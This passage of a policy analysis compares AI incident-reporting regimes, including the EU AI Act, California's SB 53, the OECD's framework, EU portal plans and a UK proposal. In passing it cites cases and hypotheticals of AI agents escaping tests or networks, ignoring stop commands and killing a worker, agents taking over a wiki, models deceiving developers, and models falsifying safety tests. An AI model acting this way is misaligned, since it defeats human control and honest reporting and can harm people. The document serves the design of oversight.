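- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does afterward, such as sharing information or opening an audit.

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. For example, a system meant for learning often conceals who reported an incident, while one meant for accountability has to identify who is responsible.

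#### Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the system over to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, this arrangement has brought in safety information that was unavailable elsewhere.

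The program is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A promise of confidentiality was evidently not enough to persuade most railroads to join.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Those programs also depend on a close relationship between regulator and industry, which in AI could make the regulator too friendly to the companies. Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of companies could be the source of a report about hundreds of agents escaping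 a hacking test, while many pilots could have reported the same near collision.

#### Mandatory reporting to an enforcer

Mandatory systems can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report a breach.

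The same research found that companies used gaps in the rules. In states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies didn't report a breach even when the thief had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A developer could similarly use SB 53's requirement of death or injury to avoid reporting a theft of model weights until someone is hurt.

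The systems in California and the EU resemble these mandatory ones more than the aviation system, because neither separates the recipient of reports from the enforcer. The AI Office receives reports and investigates the companies that file them. Cal OES is an emergency agency, so it is a little like NASA, but the Attorney General, who sues for penalties, can see the same reports.

These systems are not unusual in keeping reports confidential. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies are either open or confidential. But confidentiality weakens accountability, because the public can't judge whether the authorities responded well to a report. Manufacturers of other products have used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep defects from the public. A regulator with a weak record may also prefer not to hear about new incidents, and confidentiality makes this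 reluctance easier to hide.

#### A protected channel for near misses

The industry evidence supports different rules for near misses than for serious harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a system that collects only harmful events will miss most of the warnings. Wei and Heim also find broad agreement that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished.

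California and the EU could therefore keep mandatory reporting and penalties for serious harm, and add a voluntary channel for near misses, run by an agency that can't fine or sue anyone. The agency could remove company names where possible and wait until developers had fixed the problem before publishing what it learned. A theft of model weights should stay under the mandatory rules even if no one has been hurt, because it requires a quick response. Wei and Heim did not focus on such security incidents, so their findings are weaker evidence for leaving them to voluntary reporting.

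The protection should cover the report but not the conduct behind it. If a developer told the agency that its AI agents had escaped into the company's own network, the Attorney General couldn't use that report in a lawsuit but could still subpoena the company's logs and question its engineers. The company would lose the protection if it lied or left out an injury. Some companies would still keep quiet, as most railroads did, but an engineer arguing for disclosure could at least tell the company's lawyers what would happen to the report.

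## Whether one report could satisfy every framework

A developer could write one report that met both the EU's and California's requirements for the same incident. The developer would still have to check each legal definition separately and send the report to each authority. No portal forwards AI incident reports between the EU and California, and neither legal system accepts a report filed under the other.

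"One report" can mean four different things:

| Meaning | What the developer would do | Possible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Write one document and send it to every authority | Yes, with a few additions to the EU's list |
| One portal | Upload the document once and let the portal forward it | No |
| Deemed compliance | Report under one law, which then counts as reporting under another | Not between the EU and California |
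| One definition | Apply a single test of which events to report | No |

### One text for several authorities

The nine items in the EU Code of Practice already include most of what California wants to know.

| California's field | Closest EU items | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | When the incident started and ended | Nothing |
| Short and plain statement | The harm, the chain of events and the model involved | A summary of a few sentences |
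| Reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | The harm and the evidence of the model's involvement | An argument that the event fits one of SB 53's four categories |
| Whether the incident was associated with internal use | None | A yes or no answer |

California's report has no field for the company's response, its recommendations to the authorities, the root cause, or patterns in its monitoring data connected to the incident. A developer that wants to write a single report should therefore start from the EU's list and add to it.

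The explanation of why the event qualifies takes the most thought. California requires it, and a victim's lawyers might later use it in court. The EU's items cover facts, and none requires the company to argue that the event was a serious incident. It makes sense to put the explanation on a separate page, so that the developer can send the same facts everywhere and the explanation only where a law requires it.

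The one-word answer to the internal-use question could matter more in the EU than in California. A model that a company's European staff already use may count as being on the EU market, in which case the testing exemption would not apply. A developer hoping to rely on that exemption might hesitate to volunteer the answer to the AI Office. But omitting it would be risky, because investigators could find it in the California report if they obtained a copy.

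A combined form could have these headings:

| Heading | Who requires it | When to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stage of the report (first, update or final), contact person and list of recipients | Added for clarity | First report |
| 2. Date, or approximate start and end | EU and California | First report |
| 3. Short and plain statement | California | First report |
| 4. Model involved and chain of events | EU | First report |
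| 5. Harm and people affected | EU | First report |
| 6. Evidence of the model's involvement | EU | First report |
| 7. Connection with internal use | California | First report |
| 8. Response so far, plans and recommendations to authorities | EU | First report |
| 9. Facts still missing | EU | First report |
| 10. Root cause analysis | EU | Later |
| 11. Connected patterns, such as earlier near misses | EU | Later |
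| Separate page: reasons the event qualifies under each law | California; optional for the EU | First report |

Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant in Rotterdam ignores repeated commands to stop and releases chlorine, which kills a worker. EU law and California's SB 53 both cover the event. On the separate page for each law, the developer would write "loss of control resulting in death" for California and "death" for the EU. Everything else, including the model's name and the time of the leak, could be the same in both reports.

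#### Why the shortest deadline has to govern

If several authorities are to receive the same text, it must be ready by the shortest deadline. After the Rotterdam death, the AI Office would accept a first report within ten days and Cal OES within 15. From 2027, New York will require one within 72 hours. If the gas were still drifting toward a residential area, California's 24-hour rule would apply as well. The developer could send New York a hurried report and Cal OES a better one two weeks later, but the two authorities would then have different texts.

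The first version therefore has to be short enough to finish in about a day, and it will contain mistakes. For example, the developer might blame the agent at first and find out a week later that a broken valve caused the leak. The report should mark uncertain facts as provisional, and the developer should send every correction to every recipient. The EU Code of Practice requires updates, and SB 53 allows them. If the developer corrected only the EU version, Cal OES would have an account that the developer knew was wrong.

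#### Reasons to send California less

A cautious lawyer might still object to sending Cal OES the whole form. California doesn't require a root cause analysis, the state's Attorney General could read it, and EU confidentiality rules don't bind California officials. The lawyer would probably send only the date, the short statement, the answer about internal use and the page of reasons. The short and full versions would still contain the same basic facts, which is good enough for most purposes, though Cal OES would learn less than it would from the whole form.

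A developer that sends California a report it doesn't require also risks having the report made public. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the exemption from the Public Records Act covers "a report of a critical safety incident". A theft of model weights that injured no one is not a critical safety incident, so if a developer sent Cal OES its EU report on such a theft, the exemption might not apply. Other exemptions in California law could protect the document, but the developer would be relying on the state to invoke them. The legislature could fix this by extending the exemption to reports that developers file as a precaution.

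SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less powerful foundation models, but doesn't require it. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so some of these models will be systemic-risk models in Europe. A developer that had already written an EU report on an incident could send it to Cal OES with very little extra work.

The voluntary frameworks add nothing to the form, but a copy without trade secrets or dangerous technical details would be a reasonable way to share the incident under the Hiroshima Code.

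### The EU's plan for a single portal

For cyberattacks and data breaches, the EU has been trying to create a portal that would forward reports. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, in a companion bill to the one that amended the AI Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to the member states, describes a "single-entry point" that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run. Companies would use it for reports under five sets of rules:

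- NIS2, on the cybersecurity of essential services;
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data;
- DORA, on the computer systems of banks and other financial firms;
- the CER Directive, on the resilience of critical services such as energy and transport;
- eIDAS, on electronic identification and signatures.

The AI Act is not on the list. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* also describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included".

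The portal is meant to solve a real problem. In a survey that the Commission cites, 82% of organizations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission estimated that halving the cost of reporting would save the 160,000 organizations that NIS2 covers about €41.5 million a year, or about €260 each on average. Many of these organizations rarely have anything to report, so a company under attack would save much more. But the saving would still be negligible for a developer with billions in revenue, which would benefit mainly from a lower risk of forgetting to notify an authority during a crisis.

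The portal would not have changed what companies must report or which authorities receive it. The Commission said so, although it also planned to make the report templates more similar. Even if the AI Act had been on the list, a developer would still have had to work out whether an event was a serious incident.

#### Why governments rejected it

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to an EU reporting portal in March 2026. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argues that a company under attack needs help as well as somewhere to file a report. National cybersecurity teams provide that help, and companies have learned to trust them over the years. Most organizations also operate in only one or a few member states, so an EU portal would complicate reporting for many companies that had no cross-border problem.

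The six governments also warned that a portal holding reports from all 27 member states would be an attractive target, because the reports describe weaknesses that attackers could use. If the portal failed, every authority that depended on it would stop receiving reports at the same time. They instead proposed a public website that would show companies where and how to report but store no incident data.

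The security argument is stronger for AI than for most other industries. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and an attacker who obtained a collection of their incident reports would learn which safeguards had failed and how. The argument about national expertise is weaker, because the AI Office supervises systemic-risk models for the whole EU and few national teams have investigated an incident at a frontier developer.

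The objections largely succeeded. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), written in June, describes a compromise in which each country would set up its own entry point. Governments could decide how to organize these but would try to make them work together, and ENISA would develop open-source software for them to use. The compromise also included separate articles on harmonizing notifications and on cross-border incidents.

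The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position replaced the single portal with national entry points and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Even a quick deal would not help companies soon, because the Commission had allowed 18 months after the law enters into force to get its portal running, with up to six more if there were technical problems.

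#### Whether AI Act reports should go through a portal

For an incident that involves only the AI Act, a portal would add little, because reports on systemic-risk models already go to a single body, the EU's AI Office. Routing them through national entry points could make things worse by adding a step before they reach that office.

A portal would be more useful when one event triggers several laws. If a thief copied a model's weights and millions of users' conversations, the developer might have to report to both the AI Office and a data protection authority. The GDPR now allows 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The June compromise would extend this to 96 hours and require a report only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. Neither deadline matches the five days that signatories of the EU Code of Practice have to report a theft of weights.

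*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for a more ambitious portal that includes the AI Act, with one template and a common deadline of 72 hours. One template is a good idea. For AI incidents, the common deadline would bring forward the first report of a death from ten days to three, but delay the report on a wrecked power grid from two days to three.

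DIGITALEUROPE also wants the reporting period to start "only when an incident is confirmed", which would be a bad rule for AI. Companies often can't confirm for weeks that their model caused a harm, which is why signatories of the EU Code of Practice must report when a link is reasonably likely. Under DIGITALEUROPE's rule, a developer that strongly suspected that its model had helped destroy a hospital's records could stay silent while it investigated. Premature reports do distract engineers, as DIGITALEUROPE argues, but a short first report that can be corrected later deals with that problem without the delay.

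Cal OES built California's portal for confidential reports from developers and the public under SB 53 alone, and it does not forward anything to Europe. A joint portal for California, New York and Illinois would be more realistic than a transatlantic one, because the three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. From 2027 it would spare developers from sending nearly identical reports to four state offices. Each state could keep its own deadline, and the portal could show developers which deadline comes first.

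### Deemed compliance under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer comply by following another set of rules only if those rules are federal. Under section 22757.13(h), Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

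The next two subdivisions set out how the arrangement works:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates the federal rules.
2. A developer that wants to use them declares its intent to Cal OES.
3. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal rules, it violates SB 53.
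5. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration, or if Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it once the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

Guidance documents are normally optional, but once a developer had chosen to comply through a designated one, ignoring it would break California law. California's Attorney General could therefore enforce guidance written by a federal agency that has no power of its own to punish AI companies.

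California might also stop receiving the reports. The federal rules don't have to require any report to the state, so a developer could report an incident only to a federal agency. Cal OES's annual summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so an incident reported this way might never appear in it. Cal OES could reduce this risk by designating only rules under which the federal government shares reports with the state.

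A report to the AI Office cannot satisfy SB 53, because the law lets Cal OES recognize only federal rules as equivalent to its own. This holds even though an EU report contains much more than California requires. Deleting the word "federal" would not solve the problem, since the EU's definition doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. That is one of California's four categories, and Cal OES would have trouble calling rules equivalent if they left it out.

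A federal agency could adopt a form based on the EU's nine items, apply it to every event that SB 53 covers, and publish it as guidance. If Cal OES designated that guidance, a developer could comply with California law indirectly, by sending the federal agency the same text it sends to the AI Office. Two governments would have to cooperate to save the developer one short report, so this is unlikely to be a priority.

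Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rules, and its page on the reporting portal named none as of May 2026. The obvious candidate is the disclosure process that the White House's AI task force ordered in October 2026, but officials were still designing it. Even when they finish, its equivalence to SB 53 could be hard to judge. If the federal process required reports within a day but covered only cyberattacks, it would be stricter than SB 53 on timing but narrower in scope. SB 53 doesn't specify how Cal OES should weigh one against the other.

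#### Whether the EU has a similar rule

Article 55 of the AI Act has no similar rule for systemic-risk models. A company can't meet its duty to the AI Office by reporting to California, Washington or anyone else outside the EU.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act avoids some duplicate reports on high-risk systems, for example on medical devices. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act generally requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. This exception covers only duties under EU law, so filing a report in the United States would not reduce what a provider must report under the AI Act.

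### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD has come closest to a shared definition. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a standard list of facts about an incident that any country could collect. They began with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

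Only seven of these are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it, for instance as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- how severe the event is;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organization that developed it are all optional. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, including people who lack details a developer would have. For example, a man whose mother died after following a chatbot's advice may not know which model the chatbot used. A developer that filled in only the seven mandatory fields would meet neither California's requirements, which include the date, nor the EU's, which include the model.

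The optional criteria include several that neither law requires. One is whether the incident involved several AI systems interacting, which would have been useful after thousands of OpenAI agents took over the German wiki. Another is how much autonomy the system had, from none to acting without a human in the loop. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk partly depends on human oversight, so this information could help Cal OES judge whether a cyberattack qualifies. The framework has no direct question about internal use, but a developer could partly indicate this by marking the incident as having happened in research and development.

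#### A severity scale instead of a threshold

For comparing laws, the most useful part of the OECD's framework is its severity scale, which has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A theft of model weights that has hurt no one would probably be a hazard or a serious hazard, because the OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm. A developer could record the theft in the same format as a fatal accident, and each government could decide the level at which reporting becomes mandatory.

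The EU's definition would fit this scale fairly well, because it lists much the same harms as the OECD's and requires most of them to be serious. No single point on the scale could reproduce California's rule, because a bruise that results from a loss of control is a critical safety incident, while 60 deaths from bad medical advice probably aren't. The OECD's list of harm types also has no entry for a model that deceives its developer, so the developer would have to choose "other" or name the harm that the deception might have led to.

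The framework leaves each government to decide who must report, how quickly, to which authority, and what the penalty is for failing to report. It doesn't cover how a company should respond to an incident. A government can make more criteria mandatory and can use the framework for voluntary or compulsory reports. Perset and colleagues intended it to complement national rules, not replace them.

They argued that countries should agree on a format before building their reporting systems, because aligning the systems afterward would be expensive. The expert group's four chairs included one from the European Commission and two from US federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Safety Institute. Yet within a year, California had enacted its four fields and the Commission had published a template for the EU's nine items, and neither list matches the OECD's seven.

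Aligning the EU and California reporting systems would still be fairly easy, because they are new and few companies have to file reports. The AI Office and Cal OES could keep their own forms and tag each incident with the OECD's categories for severity, harm type and the AI system's role. That would make the two sets of data comparable without changing either law.

### Sharing reports between governments

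Governments could also pass reports to one another, so it would matter less where a developer files first. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an agreement with the other country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The exchange must also be consistent with international and trade agreements.

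It is unclear whether California could use this provision. Cal OES is a state emergency agency, so it might not count as a regulatory authority of a foreign country, and there is no sign that the EU has a confidentiality agreement with it. A federal agency would be a more natural partner.

California would also have difficulty sharing its reports with foreign governments or other states. SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies that may receive incident reports, and the "appropriate state agencies" on its list probably don't include any in New York or Illinois. Cal OES could send a report to federal officials, who might pass it on, but the section doesn't provide for them to do so.

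Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that someone has stolen its model weights. Cal OES has received no report because no one has been hurt. The AI Office could still publish a general warning that thieves may have a powerful model, but California officials would want to know which model it was and how the thieves got in, and the confidentiality rules protect those details.

Even where sharing is legal, officials need to know which incidents are serious enough to share. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. They propose a common set of triggers and thresholds, with each country free to respond under its own laws. Common triggers seem more achievable than a common legal definition, because a government could agree to warn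 others about a stolen model without requiring its own companies to report every theft.

#### The UK's proposed compact

The UK has proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30, 2026. Britain will pursue it when it leads the Group of Twenty (G20) major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that the compact would have. One is that governments and the public learn about AI risks, with developers "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". The others cover human control, independent checks and beneficial use.

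The announcement is about as vague on incident reporting as the Hiroshima Code. It doesn't define an incident, name who should receive reports or specify how quickly to report. More detail may come soon, because the UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The most useful standard for incident reporting would be a short common list of facts to report and a contact point in each government.

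Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China and India, so the compact could reach developers that none of the four frameworks covers well. But a larger group makes agreement harder. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. It would have little influence over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without the United States, and leaving out China would exclude the companies that build the strongest open-weight models.

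Britain is also about to add a reporting duty. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and cover data centers. If an intruder stole model weights from a British data center, its operator might have to report the attack days before the model's developer had to tell the AI Office. The operator might not know what the intruder had taken, so the two reports could describe the same theft very differently.

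### Whether the rules should be the same everywhere

Cutting compliance costs, the usual argument for harmonization, is a weaker reason here than in most industries because so few companies are covered. The EU's rules on reporting cyberattacks cover at least 160,000 organizations, but at most a few dozen companies build models that fall under Article 55 or SB 53. Even a developer with an incident every month could afford to fill in several forms. Duplicate reporting matters mainly because it takes up engineers' attention in the first days of an emergency, and a common text would prevent most of that without any change in the law.

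A better argument for a single report is that it would make the data comparable. If Cal OES reports two incidents in 2027 and the AI Office receives 90, no one will be able to tell whether Europe had more accidents or a broader definition. Researchers looking for patterns would have to reclassify every case by hand, and they might not have access to the cases. Shared categories for severity and harm would help a great deal, even if the authorities published only totals.

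There are good reasons to keep the legal definitions separate. California wrote its law mainly to prevent catastrophes, while the AI Act also protects people from discrimination and other violations of their rights. Cal OES, an agency set up to handle disasters, would have little use for reports about biased hiring tools. Wei and Heim treat the policy goal as a basic design choice, and a single definition would have to serve several goals. It would probably be too broad for Cal OES or too narrow for the EU.

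Separate rules also let one authority catch what another misses. Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold, but the AI Office still demanded information from OpenAI. If both had used California's definition, OpenAI could have argued to both that it had nothing to report. Separate rules also help when a model falsifies safety tests without hurting anyone, because SB 53 requires a report and the EU definition doesn't.

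Governments also risk agreeing on the weakest rule available. Industry groups push for harmonization partly because they expect it to lighten their duties, as in DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to wait for confirmation. SB 53's federal clause guards against this better than most, since the federal rules must be substantially equivalent or stricter and Cal OES must withdraw its approval if they are later weakened. Any agreement between California and the EU should include the same two protections.

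The best arrangement would standardize the facts in a report and let each government decide which events require one. Developers can prepare the combined form before lawmakers act and practice using it with a hypothetical theft of model weights. The exercise would quickly show whether anyone at the company knows which version of a model was running, who keeps the access logs, and how to reach officials in Brussels and Sacramento outside office hours.
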